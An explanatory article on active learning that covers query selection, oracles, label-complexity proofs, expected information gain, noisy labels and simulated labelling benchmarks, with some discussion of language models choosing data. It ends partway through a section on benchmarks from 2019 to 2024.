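# Active learning and data acquisition by AI systems: can models choose which questions and sources to pursue?

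## What it means for a learning system to choose its data

Active learning is machine learning in which the system chooses which data to obtain, usually which examples a person should label. A label is the answer that goes with an example, such as "spam" for an email or "malignant" for a scan. In passive learning, the system is given a random sample or a set that someone else picked. *Improving Generalization with Active Learning* (Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, 1994) defines active learning more broadly, as any learning in which the program has some control over its training inputs. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2010) states the hypothesis behind the field, that a learner that helps choose its data will perform better with less training.

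Suppose the owner of a spam filter receives two hundred messages a day and is willing to label ten of them. A passive filter learns from whichever ten the owner marks, or from ten drawn at random. An active filter chooses the ten itself. It might skip a lottery scam and a note from the owner's sister, since it already classifies both with confidence, and request a label for a delivery notice that shares half its wording with last week's frauds. The owner, the learning method and the number of labels stay the same, so any difference in the resulting filter comes from which messages were labeled. Researchers therefore usually compare an active learner with a random baseline, which is the same learner trained on the same number of randomly chosen examples.

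### Query, oracle, pool and budget

The filter's request for a judgement is called a query, a term that covers any request for data by a learner, whether for a label, an answer, an experiment or a document. The source that answers a query is called the oracle. Here the oracle is the owner, but it can also be a laboratory instrument, a database or another model. Despite the name, oracles can be unreliable, since human oracles get tired and distracted, as Settles points out, and instruments have noise.

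The pool is the fixed set of unlabelled examples a learner may choose from, and the budget is the limit on its queries. *TREC 2006 Spam Track Overview* (Cormack, 2006) describes a contest with all of these parts. (TREC is a series of text-retrieval evaluations that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology organises.) Each filter received the older nine tenths of a mail collection without judgements. It could then ask for the true class of a set number of messages (100, 200, 400, 800 and so on) before it had to classify the newest tenth. A program, rather than a user, answered each request by looking it up in a file of existing judgements.

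The following year, TREC (2007) added a version without a pool, which is closer to how people use a filter. As the filter classified each message, it also had to decide whether to use one of its fixed number of requests on that message.

A learner can also make up its queries. Settles recounts that in 1992 Lang and Baum had a neural network generate images of handwritten characters for people to label. Many of the images were unrecognisable hybrids of several characters. Choosing queries from a pool of real examples avoids this problem.

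Researchers tend to measure a budget in queries because they are easy to count, but some queries take much longer to answer than others. According to figures Settles cites, a linguist can take ten minutes to mark the words in one minute of speech and nearly seven hours to mark the phonemes, or individual sounds.

### What a system can choose

In most of the work Settles surveyed, the learner chooses only which examples to have labeled, as in the spam case. The form of the answer is fixed in advance.

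A system can also choose the question to ask. The filter could ask different questions about the same mail, such as whether a message is spam, whether the word "invoice" is a useful clue, or whether the owner has an account with a certain bank. Settles describes text classifiers that mix such queries, asking for the class of one document and then whether the word "puck" helps to tell sports documents apart. The answer to a good question can determine the labels of many examples at once. But the learner needs some idea of which questions people can answer.

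A learning system can also choose which action or experiment to perform. King and colleagues built a "robot scientist", which Settles also discusses, to work out metabolic pathways in yeast. The program selected a yeast mutant and a mixture of chemicals to grow it in, a laboratory robot carried out the test, and the label was whether the mutant thrived. Unlike requests for labels, experiments use up material, and some alter the thing under study or do damage. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards for its actions, acting to learn about an environment rather than to collect immediate reward is called exploration. A chess program that only repeats moves that have won before will never discover better ones.

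Finally, a system can choose which source to consult, which means choosing the oracle. In work that Settles summarises, Donmez and colleagues had the learner estimate how reliable each annotator was and send later queries only to the more reliable ones. A search agent makes a similar choice when it picks from twenty web pages, but the people who wrote them may strongly want it to choose theirs.

### Who decides

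A rule written by people can make any of these choices. *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers* (Lewis and Gale, 1994) describes one such rule. A classifier gives each unlabelled text a probability of belonging to some category. The program picks the few texts with probabilities closest to one half, a person labels them, and the program trains a new classifier on everything labelled so far. This repeats for as long as the person is willing to label more texts. Anyone can read the rule and check a particular choice against it.

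A selection rule learned in training is harder to inspect than a written one. *From Selection to Generation* (Xia, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) surveys systems that use large language models, networks trained to predict text, to select data. Some of these systems prompt the model to rank unlabelled examples by how useful they would be. The model's criterion for usefulness comes from its training and nobody wrote it down, so people can test it but cannot read it.

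An agent may also set the aim. Suppose the owner of the mailbox gives an agent full access and the instruction "make my email less of a burden". Before the agent can rank queries, it has to decide whether the problem is spam, newsletters or unanswered letters from colleagues, because each would make different messages worth asking about.

Each kind of choice can fall to each kind of decider:

| What the system chooses | Rule written by people | Rule learned in training | Agent that also sets the aim |
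|---|---|---|---|
| Example to label | Pick the message with a spam probability closest to one half | A language model ranks messages by usefulness | The agent decides which classifier to build, then picks examples for it |
| Question to ask | Ask about the word that divides the mail most evenly | A model trained on dialogues asks its user to clarify a request | The agent decides what it needs to know about its user |
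| Action or experiment | Run the test with the lowest expected total cost | A game-playing program learns when to try an unfamiliar move | The agent picks a hypothesis and designs a test of it |
| Source to consult | Send queries to the annotators with the best record | A search model learns which pages to open | The agent picks a topic, then its reading |

Most of the evidence concerns written and learned rules for choosing data. With these rules, someone else has set the aim, so an experimenter can score the choices against it. When the agent also sets the aim, it is hard for an observer to tell a poor query from one that serves an unexpected aim.

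### Early history

The idea has roots in statistics, where it is usually called optimal experimental design. In *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, Lindley (1956) applied Claude Shannon's measure of information, devised for communication, to experiments. The experimenter first expresses existing knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of the unknown quantity. Roughly, an experiment is more valuable the more its result is expected to reduce the uncertainty in that distribution. This expected reduction is now called expected information gain. Lindley had in mind experiments that people run to gain knowledge rather than to make a particular decision.

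Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, asked which kinds of question would let a program identify an unknown set. Angluin let the learner put six kinds of query to oracles, whereas the usual assumption had been that it simply receives classified examples. In Angluin's poker example, the unknown set is all pairs of hands in which the first beats the second. In a membership query, the learner presents two particular hands and asks whether the pair belongs. In an equivalence query, it proposes a whole description, such as "the first hand contains two or three cards of equal value", and the oracle returns a counterexample if the description is wrong. With the other four, the learner asks whether its guess lies inside the target set, contains it, has nothing in common with it, or covers everything outside it. Angluin doubted that a human expert could reliably answer equivalence queries,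 and suggested testing the guess on random examples instead.

MacKay (1992), in *Information-Based Objective Functions for Active Data Selection*, applied the statistical approach to learning algorithms and scored each candidate measurement by how informative it was expected to be. MacKay derived three different criteria, depending on what the measurement should be informative about, so someone has to say what the data are for even when the rule for choosing them is purely mathematical. All three criteria assume that the learner's set of hypotheses is correct, which MacKay thought might be their main weakness.

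In 1994, Cohn and colleagues addressed the case where unlabelled examples are plentiful but labels are hard to get. In their method, selective sampling, the learner draws an unlabelled example, which is easy, and then decides whether to request its label. It requests labels only in the "region of uncertainty", the part of the domain where two hypotheses that fit all the data so far still disagree. Cohn and colleagues also warned that a single neural network does not identify this region reliably, because training tends to make it overconfident in areas where it has no training examples. A rule that queries only where the network is uncertain can therefore miss such an area entirely.

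Lewis and Gale worked on sorting news items, where random samples can miss rare categories. If one text in a thousand belongs to a category and someone has time to label five hundred, the sample will usually contain no examples of it. Their alternative was to choose the query whose answer the model is least sure of, which they called uncertainty sampling, a name that is still used.

### Why the choice matters for language models

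Large language models have learned passively, from text that people wrote for other purposes and that developers chose to keep. This text was cheap only because hardly any developers paid the writers. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated what it would cost to pay people to write the training sets of 64 models from scratch. Even assuming low wages, it would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models.

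Developers now pay for specialist work. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, lists advertised rates of up to $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney, $170 for an expert in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for a software engineer. Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, an average of more than $130 each, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). At these prices, it matters which contract the attorney reads, just as it matters which ten messages the mailbox owner sees.

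Language models have also changed where examples and labels can come from. Lewis and Gale set aside invented queries because a human teacher probably could not make sense of text composed by an algorithm. Language models can produce readable text, and Xia and colleagues describe systems in which a model writes new examples instead of selecting them from a pool, and others in which a model supplies the labels. The budget then has to include the cost of running the model. Xia and colleagues caution that a model replacing the human oracle can carry biases from its own training data. If the same model writes and labels an example, there may be no outside check to catch an error that affects both steps.

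Language models can now act through a harness, the software around a model that gives it memory and tools. This lets a model search the web, read what it finds, run code and direct laboratory equipment. Each search term, page and experiment is a query in the sense above, and in a long task the model may make many queries without a person choosing any of them.

### Kinds of evidence

Under stated assumptions, such as that the oracle never errs, proofs can establish how many labels a learner needs to reach a given error. This number is its label complexity. Proofs can also establish whether choosing which examples to label can lower it. Simulated labelling campaigns drop some of the assumptions. The experimenter takes a dataset that people have already labelled, hides the labels, and reveals one whenever the learner requests it. This can show whether a selection rule would have beaten random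 choice on that dataset. Finding out whether anyone considers the rule worth the trouble of installing requires asking practitioners.

Controlled tests put a language model in a guessing game or an unfamiliar environment whose workings the experimenter knows. The experimenter can therefore calculate how much each question or action could have revealed, and can distinguish a model that asks good questions from one that only answers them well. These tests do not show whether choosing data well produces a better model. To test that, developers train a model on data that it or another model selected or wrote, and compare the result with training on other data.

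Laboratory systems run experiments with physical instruments, real costs and results that nobody knew beforehand, so they can show whether a machine's choice of experiment is useful to science. Audits of search agents record which sources deployed systems consult when people ask them ordinary questions. An audit can reveal a pattern, such as a preference for certain publishers, but often can't explain it. Formal models of safe exploration and of asking for help address when a learner can seek information without doing something irreversible, which bears directly on how much freedom to give a system designed to choose data.

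## Proofs and formulas for the value of a query

### Finding a cut-off on a line

Suppose a program scores every message in the mailbox from 0 to 1, with the scores spread evenly over that range, and the owner considers everything above some cut-off to be spam. The filter has the scores but not the cut-off. If it places the cut-off 0.001 too high or too low, it misclassifies one message in a thousand.

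An active filter can use binary search to find the cut-off score for spam. It first requests a label for a message with a score near 0.5. If the owner marks that message as spam, the cut-off must be lower, so the filter next requests a label for a message near 0.25. Each answer halves the range that could contain the cut-off, leaving a range 1/1,024 long after ten answers.

A passive filter depends on random messages falling close to the cut-off. With n random labels, the nearest labelled messages on either side of the cut-off are on average about 2/n apart. If the filter uses the middle of that gap as its estimate, it needs on the order of 1,000 labels to come within 0.001 of the cut-off and about a million to come within a millionth, compared with 20 for binary search.

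The label complexity of a problem is the number of labels a learner needs to reach, with probability at least 1 − δ, an error of at most ε, where the user sets ε and δ in advance. For cut-offs, it grows in proportion to 1/ε for a passive learner and to log(1/ε) for an active one, which theorists call an exponential improvement. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) presents this as the canonical example and counts only calls to the labelling oracle. That count leaves out unlabelled messages, although binary search needs many of them. The search can get within 0.001 of the cut-off only if the pool contains a message that close, so a filter that requests ten labels may have to hold thousands of messages.

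An active learner can always imitate a passive one by requesting labels in random order. The best active method therefore never needs more labels than the best passive one, as Hanneke and Yang (2014) point out in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*. However, a particular selection rule can still do worse than random choice, and even the best method may save very few labels.

### Where the remaining rules disagree

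Binary search requires the messages to have an order, but the selective sampling of Cohn and colleagues does not. Their method tracks the version space, the set of rules that fit every label received so far. In the mailbox, these are all the cut-offs between the highest-scoring message known to be legitimate and the lowest-scoring message known to be spam. The region of uncertainty, which later work calls the region of disagreement, is the set of messages that score between those two.

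The algorithm, named CAL after its inventors' initials, gets the label of a random message from this region, discards every rule that the label contradicts, and repeats. On the mailbox, it cuts the gap at a random place instead of in the middle, so it needs about 15 labels on average, compared with 10 for binary search.

How well CAL does on other problems depends on how quickly the region of disagreement shrinks as the surviving rules improve. Hanneke's disagreement coefficient measures this. Take the true rule h* and collect all the rules that differ from it on at most a fraction r of examples. Then find the share of examples on which any two of the collected rules disagree, and divide it by r. The coefficient θ is the largest value of this ratio:

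θ = sup over r > 0 of P(DIS(B(h*, r))) / r

Here B(h*, r) is the set of nearby rules, DIS is their region of disagreement, and P is the probability that a random example falls in that region. In the mailbox example, the nearby rules are the cut-offs within r of the true one. They disagree on a stretch 2r long, so θ is 2.

In *The True Sample Complexity of Active Learning*, Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman cite a bound for CAL of θ × d labels, multiplied by a power of the logarithm of 1/(εδ), so a small θ means an exponential improvement. Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a class of rules is by the largest number of examples that its rules can label in every possible combination. It is 1 for cut-offs and 2 for intervals. Similar results exist for more complex classes, such as decision trees. *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) describes an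 algorithm for them in which, under stated assumptions, the number of queries grows only as a power of the logarithm of the dataset's size.

### The very short interval

Now suppose fraudsters controlled a colleague's account for one continuous stretch of last year. Every message sent from the account during that stretch is fraudulent, and the rest are genuine. The filter has the messages in date order and must find where the stretch begins and ends.

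Binary search cannot start, because if the owner marks a message from June as genuine, the break-in might have come before or after June. The filter must first find one fraudulent message, and until then it can do little better than try dates at random. If the break-in lasted 1% of the year, finding one takes about 100 requests on average. Two binary searches, for the beginning and the end, then take about ten requests each. The total of about 120 is far below the thousand or more that a passive filter needs for an error of 0.001. But if the break-in lasted 0.1% of the year, a little under nine hours, the first step alone takes about 1,000 requests and the active filter saves almost no requests.

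For a break-in that lasted a fraction w of the year, the disagreement coefficient is about 1/w when w is below a quarter. If there was no break-in, the coefficient is infinite, because the nearly correct intervals are all very short and can lie anywhere in the year.

Hanneke and Yang found that a property called the star number separates the easy classes from the hard ones. It is the size of the largest set of examples in which, starting from one fixed rule in the class, any single label can be flipped by switching to another rule in the class that agrees on the rest of the set. For cut-offs the star number is 2, since a small shift can flip only the nearest message on either side. For intervals it has no limit, since starting from a rule that labels every message "no break-in", a short enough interval can flip any one of them. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership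 Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) restates the result for error-free labels. In the worst case, the number of labels a learner with a pool needs grows as log(1/ε) if the star number is finite, and at least as fast as 1/ε, as in passive learning, if it is infinite.

Theorists knew that intervals and some other classes could require on the order of 1/ε labels well before Hanneke and Yang defined the star number. Balcan and colleagues argued in 2008 that these earlier results had led some people to conclude, wrongly, that active learning does not help with most problems. The usual definition requires the learner to produce a good classifier and to guarantee that its error is below ε. If there was no break-in, a filter that starts by assuming there was none needs no labels to be correct. But to prove that there was no fraudulent stretch longer than 0.001 of the year, it has to check a sizeable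 share of a thousand separate slots. Balcan and colleagues therefore counted the labels needed until the classifier is good, whether or not the learner can verify this.

Counted this way, the search for the break-in takes about 1/w + 2 log₂(1/ε) labels. The first term depends on the length of the break-in but not on ε. For the nine-hour break-in and an error of one in 100,000, the total is roughly 1,000 + 34 labels, compared with about 100,000 for a passive filter. Balcan and colleagues proved that for every class with a finite VC dimension and every distribution of examples, some active learner needs a number of labels that grows more slowly than 1/ε. For many natural classes, including intervals, the growth is logarithmic. They also constructed distributions, which they call somewhat contrived, for which the growth is not logarithmic even under this definition.

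This restores active learning's advantage only in the limit. An advantage that appears later doesn't help someone who has a budget of 500 labels to find a nine-hour break-in. *Universal Rates for Active Learning* notes that most of the theory concerns the worst case over a family of distributions. In that worst case, the break-in is always too short to find within the budget.

Verification also matters in practice because an owner who cannot tell whether the filter is good does not know when to stop labelling. The owner can check a finished filter on random messages, but it must classify about 3,000 of them without a mistake to give 95% confidence that its error rate is below 0.001. Choosing the training labels well does not reduce that number.

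### When some labels are wrong

The methods so far assume that one rule in the class fits every label. CAL needs this assumption because it permanently discards any rule that contradicts a label, so if the owner mislabels one message, CAL discards the correct rule. Binary search is just as fragile, since a wrong first answer sends it into the wrong half of the range. If each of its ten answers is right 95% of the time, the chance that all ten are right is only about 60%.

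The agnostic setting does not assume that any rule in the class is perfect. The best rule has some error L*, and the learner must find a rule whose error is within ε of L*. L* includes errors from mistaken labels and from patterns the class cannot express, such as an owner whose taste in newsletters follows no cut-off.

Active learners have a further problem because they mostly query hard cases, and a rule that does badly on those may be the best one for the mail as a whole. Weighting the labels can correct for this. The algorithm in *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) requests each label with a known probability and counts a queried message ten times if it had a one-in-ten chance of being queried, which makes the estimates of error unbiased.

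According to *Activized Learning* (2011), the first real progress on active learning with noisy labels came in 2006, when Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford published an algorithm called A² (for "agnostic active") and showed that it beat the known results for passive learning in some special cases. The general bounds that followed all had the disagreement coefficient, or a similar quantity, in their largest term. A large coefficient can cancel the whole benefit of active learning, so for about two decades nobody knew whether every class could gain from it when labels are noisy.

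In 2025 Hanneke, in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*, proved that every class can. The theorem concerns the leading term, the part of the label complexity that dominates as ε becomes small. For passive learning, Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, established the best achievable error for a given number of labels, up to constant factors. Solving their formula for the number of labels gives a leading term of

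L* × (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

Hanneke's leading term for active learning is smaller by a factor proportional to L*, which makes it, again up to a constant,

L*² × (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

If a class has a VC dimension of 10 and a best possible error of 10%, and the owner wants to be 95% sure of an error no higher than 11%, then L* is 0.1, ε is 0.01, and d + log(1/δ) is about 13. The passive term is 13,000 and the active term is 1,300. Only the ratio between them means much, because the constant in Mathiasen and colleagues' bound is 700 million, so the formula cannot predict how many labels a real filter would need.

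Comparing two candidate filters shows where the extra factor comes from. Suppose each is wrong on about 10% of the mail. Whenever they disagree, one of them must be wrong, so they disagree on at most about 20% of messages. Labels for the remaining messages, roughly 80% or more, don't help determine which filter is better. An active learner can skip these labels, which a passive learner would collect anyway.

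In a whole class of filters, each pair may disagree on only a fifth of the mail, but the fifths for different pairs can together cover all of it, which is why the earlier bounds included the disagreement coefficient. *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) describes the 2025 solution as adaptively isolating the regions with high variance, and uses a related method for passive learning. Its algorithm looks for pairs of nearly optimal rules that disagree on a large region and treats that region separately, while gradually pruning the class.

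The saving is much smaller than in binary search. Both leading terms grow as 1/ε², so halving ε takes four times as many labels with either method, and the active learner's advantage stays at the same factor. That factor is only about 2.5 when the best possible error is 40%. When the best possible error is zero, both leading terms vanish and the smaller terms determine how many labels are needed, so the theorem does not make the short interval with clean labels any easier to learn.

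An optimal method may also be too slow to run. *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (Price and Zhou, 2023) shows that if some method reaches an error close to the best possible with m queries, its algorithm reaches an error of the same order on the same problem with about m × log|H| queries, where |H| is the number of rules in the class. For a million rules, the logarithm is about 20. The paper also proves that improving on this factor of log|H| in general is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm that does so is unlikely to exist.

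### Invented queries

A learner that can make up its own examples, as in Angluin's membership queries, escapes some of these limits. Suppose a filter uses a straight line to separate spam from other mail, based on the number of links and the number of words in capitals in each message. If the messages in the pool happen to lie on a circle when plotted, a line can separate any one of them from all the others. As with the short interval, the learner may then need labels for nearly every message to find the one on the far side of the line.

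If the learner can invent messages, it can query points outside the circle. The spam side of a line is a half-plane, and far enough from the centre any half-plane covers close to half of all directions. Three invented messages far out in evenly spaced directions will therefore include at least one on the spam side, and from there the learner can use binary search. Wang and Dughmi use the circle, or more generally a convex curve, to show that for lines in a plane the label complexity is proportional to 1/ε with a pool and to log(1/ε) with invented queries. Intervals stay hard in both cases, since a short interval does not get any wider elsewhere. Which classes benefit is still an open question, but Wang and Dughmi conjecture that it depends on a halving property, roughly whether a fixed number of invented queries can always rule out a good share of the remaining rules.

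A learner that makes up the messages it asks about still needs to see real ones. Otherwise, it could learn the rule well for one kind of message when all the real messages are of another kind.

The trick of looking far away depends on clean labels. Hardly any real messages lie far out, so every label there could be wrong without raising the best possible error. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) considers rules of this kind, with any number of features, for Gaussian data. When some labels may be wrong, the learner again needs about 1/p queries (or 1/ε, if that is smaller) to find its first examples of the rarer class, where p is that class's fraction of the data.

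A learner that chooses from a rich enough pool of unlabeled examples can do about as well as one that invents its own, because the pool will contain a real example close to any the learner might invent. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (Sharma, 2026) gives two sufficient conditions for this when boundaries are flat and pass through the origin, so that only an example's direction matters. Examples must occur in every direction or its opposite, and no flat boundary may have a positive share of the examples lying exactly on it. The pool learner then needs about as many labels as the inventing learner, apart from logarithmic factors. If either condition fails, there are cases in which the pool learner needs on the order of 1/ε labels, however large the pool, while the inventing learner needs on the order of log(1/ε).

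Even when both conditions hold, the pool may have to be very large. In Sharma's construction, its size grows exponentially with the number of features. If there are three or more features, then for any limit on pool size fixed in advance, there is a distribution that meets both conditions but for which the learner again needs 1/ε labels.

People could not answer some invented queries. The far-off points in the example might stand for a message with ten thousand links, or an impossible one with minus four hundred. Binary search between two real examples causes a different problem, because it moves towards the boundary between the categories, where mixtures of the two are most common. The unrecognisable characters that Lang and Baum's network generated were mixtures of this kind. Instruments have less trouble with invented queries. For example, King's robot scientist could grow yeast in any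 mixture of chemicals it could prepare, whether or not the mixture would have meant anything to a biologist.

### Expected information gain

These results count the total number of labels a learner requests. A learner also has to rank the questions it could ask next, and the standard score is Lindley's expected information gain. This method assigns a probability to each rule instead of keeping a set of surviving rules.

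Uncertainty is measured here by entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum runs over the possibilities and p is the probability of each. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty of one fair coin toss. If a detective has eight equally likely suspects, the entropy is 3 bits, since three perfect yes-or-no questions would identify the culprit. The gain from a question is the entropy before the answer minus the average entropy after it:

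gain = H(culprit) − average of H(culprit | answer)

Suppose four of the eight suspects had a key to the house. If the detective asks whether the culprit had a key, four suspects remain whatever the answer, so the entropy falls to 2 bits and the gain is 1 bit. If the detective asks whether the gardener did it, there is a 1/8 chance of a yes, which leaves no uncertainty, and a 7/8 chance of a no, which leaves seven suspects and 2.81 bits of entropy. The average remaining entropy is 2.46 bits, so the gain is 0.54 bits.

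The same quantity has a second form, which starts from the answer:

gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | culprit)

The first term is how unsure the detective is of the answer. The second is how unsure the detective would still be after learning who the culprit was, which is the part of the uncertainty due to noise. This form is often easier to compute, since there may be millions of hypotheses and only two possible answers. If a witness who saw nothing answers by tossing a coin, the detective is unsure of the answer, but knowing the culprit wouldn't reduce that uncertainty, so the question has no value.

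| Question | Uncertainty of the answer | Uncertainty left once the culprit is known | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the culprit have a key? (4 of 8 did) | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Was it the gardener? (1 of 8) | 0.54 bit | 0 bits | 0.54 bit |
| Any question answered by coin toss | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Uncertainty sampling, Lewis and Gale's rule, uses only the first column of numbers. It rates the coin toss as highly as the question about the key and higher than the question about the gardener. In a mailbox, it would keep asking about the kind of message that the owner marks as spam on some days and keeps on others. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) calls this behaviour "noise-seeking" and describes it as common in active learning. Its remedy is to let the classifier decline to answer when the possible labels are almost equally likely. The classifier then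 doesn't need labels for such cases, and its label complexity is exponentially lower than that of active learners that must always answer.

Models with many parameters have too many hypotheses to list. A practical substitute is a committee, a set of models that all fit the data so far. *ATLAS* (2026), a paper on automating the construction of scientific theories, traces this approach from "query by committee", which queries the example the members disagree on most, to Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD). The BALD score is the information gain about the model's parameters, which a committee can estimate with the second form above.

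Suppose all ten members of a committee give a message a 50% chance of being spam. The average prediction has the maximum entropy of 1 bit, but so does each member's prediction, so the score is 0. For another message, five members give a probability of 95% and five give 5%. The average is again 50%, but each member's prediction is fairly certain, with an entropy of only 0.29 bit, so the score is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71. Uncertainty sampling cannot distinguish these two messages.

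The value of a high score depends on what the information is about, as MacKay's three criteria implied. A detective can gain many bits about the suspects' shoe sizes without getting closer to an arrest. Even bits about who the culprit is may have no practical value, for example if a question only distinguishes between suspects the police would release anyway. The score is also only as reliable as the probabilities used to compute it, whether they come from a committee or, as in some of the tests in the next sections, from a language model.

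### Sources with different prices and error rates

The same formula can be used to choose whom to ask. Suppose two witnesses can say whether the culprit had a key. One is right 90% of the time and charges 2 units for an answer, and the other is right 70% of the time and charges 0.5. Each witness's answer has 1 bit of uncertainty. Even if the culprit were known, the witnesses' mistakes would leave 0.47 bit of uncertainty about the better witness's answer and 0.88 bit about the worse one's. The gains are therefore 0.53 bit and 0.12 bit.

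Dividing by the price gives 0.27 bit per unit for the expensive witness and 0.24 for the cheap one. If the expensive witness's price rises from 2 to 2.3, its figure falls to 0.23 and the cheap witness ranks first. The same happens if the cheap witness's price drops from 0.5 to 0.44. So a learner that ranks sources this way will change which one it prefers when prices shift by about a tenth, even if the sources' reliability stays the same.

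The question matters as well as the source. A 90% reliable answer about the key yields almost exactly as much as a certain answer about the gardener. Proactive learning means choosing the question and the oracle together when oracles differ in price and reliability. The detective in this example knew the error rates, but a real learner has to estimate them, and Donmez and colleagues address this part of the problem in their work on finding reliable annotators. The learner can estimate the rates by asking questions it already knows the answers to, but those also cost money. A source's usefulness depends on how predictable its errors are, so a witness who is wrong 90% of the time is as useful as one who is right 90% of the time, provided the detective knows it.

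Gain per unit of cost can mislead when the learner buys several answers. If the cheap witness charges 0.4, one answer gives 0.30 bit per unit, clearly more than the expensive witness gives. With 2 units the detective can hear from five such cheap witnesses. If their errors are independent, the five answers together yield 0.45 bit, less than the 0.53 bit from one answer by the expensive witness, because each further answer partly repeats what the earlier ones revealed. If all five had copied their story from one person, the detective would have paid for five answers and gained only 0.12 bit. Web pages often copy each other, so a search agent that treats every page as an independent witness will overestimate what it has learned.

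### What the proofs assume

Most of the theorems and the information-gain formula assume that the truth lies in a known class of hypotheses. Suppose the true cut-off for spam is 0.9, but the owner also wants to block fake invoices with scores between 0.2 and 0.3. Binary search queries 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, and never reaches the invoices. Ten random labels would have included at least one of them about 65% of the time. *ATLAS* cites studies of scientific models in which random experiments sometimes did better than those active learning selected, when the truth was complex or the class of models was too restrictive. The agnostic theory allows for a class without a perfect rule, but it guarantees only the best rule within that class.

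The correct rule also has to stay the same. An active learner treats a region as settled once the surviving rules agree on it. If the owner becomes stricter and the cut-off moves from 0.9 to 0.8, the filter won't request labels for messages near 0.8, because an old answer at 0.875 ruled out any cut-off that low. Requesting labels for a few random messages every month would reveal the change, but those labels will usually be wasted.

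The noisy-label results allow for mistakes by the oracle but assume that they follow a fixed pattern. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) reviews evidence that annotators disagree with one another, and with their own earlier labels, in a wide range of tasks and not only subjective ones. The theory may therefore count an annotator's considered second opinion as noise. A source with something to gain from a false answer is a more serious problem, because a learner that uses fewer labels depends more on each one. One false answer to the first question of a binary search can move the cut-off by half the range, while one false label among a thousand random ones hardly matters. The formulas also give no special weight to questions that cause lasting damage, which need a different kind of proof.

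Finally, always asking the question with the highest immediate gain is a greedy rule, and it can miss questions that are only useful together. Suppose four of the eight suspects work the day shift and four the night shift. Each week, one shift is randomly assigned red badges and the other blue. A witness remembers the colour of the culprit's badge. The colour alone gives the detective 0 bits about the culprit, and so does the staff roster that lists which shift wore red that week, but together they give 1 bit.

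A greedy detective would ignore both and keep questioning witnesses who are right about the shift 70% of the time, gaining 0.12 bit from the first witness and 0.22 bit from the first two together. The detective could avoid this mistake by also counting information about the badges as a gain, but then many useless facts would score well too. Scoring questions in pairs would work, but a hundred possible questions make 4,950 pairs and more than 160,000 sets of three.

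## Simulated labelling campaigns and practitioners' reports

Hanneke's 2025 theorem guarantees that some active learner beats passive learning, but not that any commonly used selection rule does so on a given dataset. To test whether a rule does, researchers almost always run a simulation, because paying people to label data separately for each rule would cost much more.

### How a simulation works

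The experimenter starts with a dataset that people have finished labelling. A common choice is CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten categories such as frogs and trucks. A typical experiment has five steps:

1. Set aside 10,000 photographs for testing and hide the labels of the other 50,000.
2. Reveal the labels of a small random sample, say 1,000, and train a model on them.
3. Let the selection rule score every photograph that is still unlabelled, and reveal the labels of the 1,000 with the highest scores.
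4. Retrain the model on everything labelled so far and measure its accuracy on the test photographs.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the budget runs out.

The experimenter plots accuracy against the number of labels to get a learning curve, then repeats the procedure with randomly drawn batches as a baseline. Suppose random choice reaches 90% accuracy with 10,000 labels, while the selection rule reaches 90% with 8,000 and 91% with 10,000. A paper can report this as 20% fewer labels or as a gain of one percentage point in accuracy. Learning curves flatten as labels accumulate, so late in a campaign a small gain in accuracy can correspond to a large reduction in labels.

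It is hard to judge a selection rule from its learning curve without a random-sampling baseline. McEwen, Zhang and Stowell (2026), in *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring*, give the example of camera traps, which take millions of nearly identical pictures of the same clearing. A model may need labels for under 1% of such an archive, but a random 1% might have worked just as well.

The simulated oracle is also better than a real one because it labels every photograph immediately and for free, however blurred the image.

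### How the main rules choose

Uncertainty sampling has several versions. They agree when there are two categories but can differ when there are more. Suppose a filter sorts mail into spam, newsletters and personal letters, and has to choose between two messages:

| | Message A | Message B | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the three categories | 50%, 49%, 1% | 40%, 30%, 30% | |
| Least confidence: lowest top probability | 50% | 40% | B |
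| Margin: smallest gap between the top two | 1 point | 10 points | A |
| Entropy: most uncertainty overall | 1.07 bits | 1.57 bits | B |

Query by committee can measure disagreement among its models in several ways. For classification, a simple score is the share of votes that did not go to the most popular category. When the models predict numbers, the score is usually the variance of their predictions.

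BALD also measures disagreement, using the information-gain score described earlier. Training many large networks takes a lot of computation, so researchers usually create a committee from one network using dropout, which switches off a random part of the network for each prediction.

Core-set chooses examples by the distances between them and ignores the model's predictions. A neural network turns each example into a list of numbers, which acts as a position in space, and similar examples end up close together. The common version picks the example farthest from its nearest labelled neighbour, treats it as labelled, and repeats until the batch is full.

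BADGE combines uncertainty with variety. For each example, it calculates how training on that example, with the network's own best guess as the label, would change the network's last layer. A large change means the network's prediction is uncertain. BADGE then picks examples whose changes are large and differ from each other. Two copies of the same confusing message would cause the same change, so BADGE is unlikely to pick both.

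### Benchmarks from 2019 to 2024

Papers that introduced a new selection rule usually reported that it beat the older ones. In *Parting with Illusions about Deep Active Learning*, Mittal, Tatarchenko and colleagues (2019) tested several rules under the same conditions on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories. They started with 5,000 labels and added 2,500 at a time until they reached 20,000. With plain training, every rule beat random choice on CIFAR-10, the best by 3.2%.

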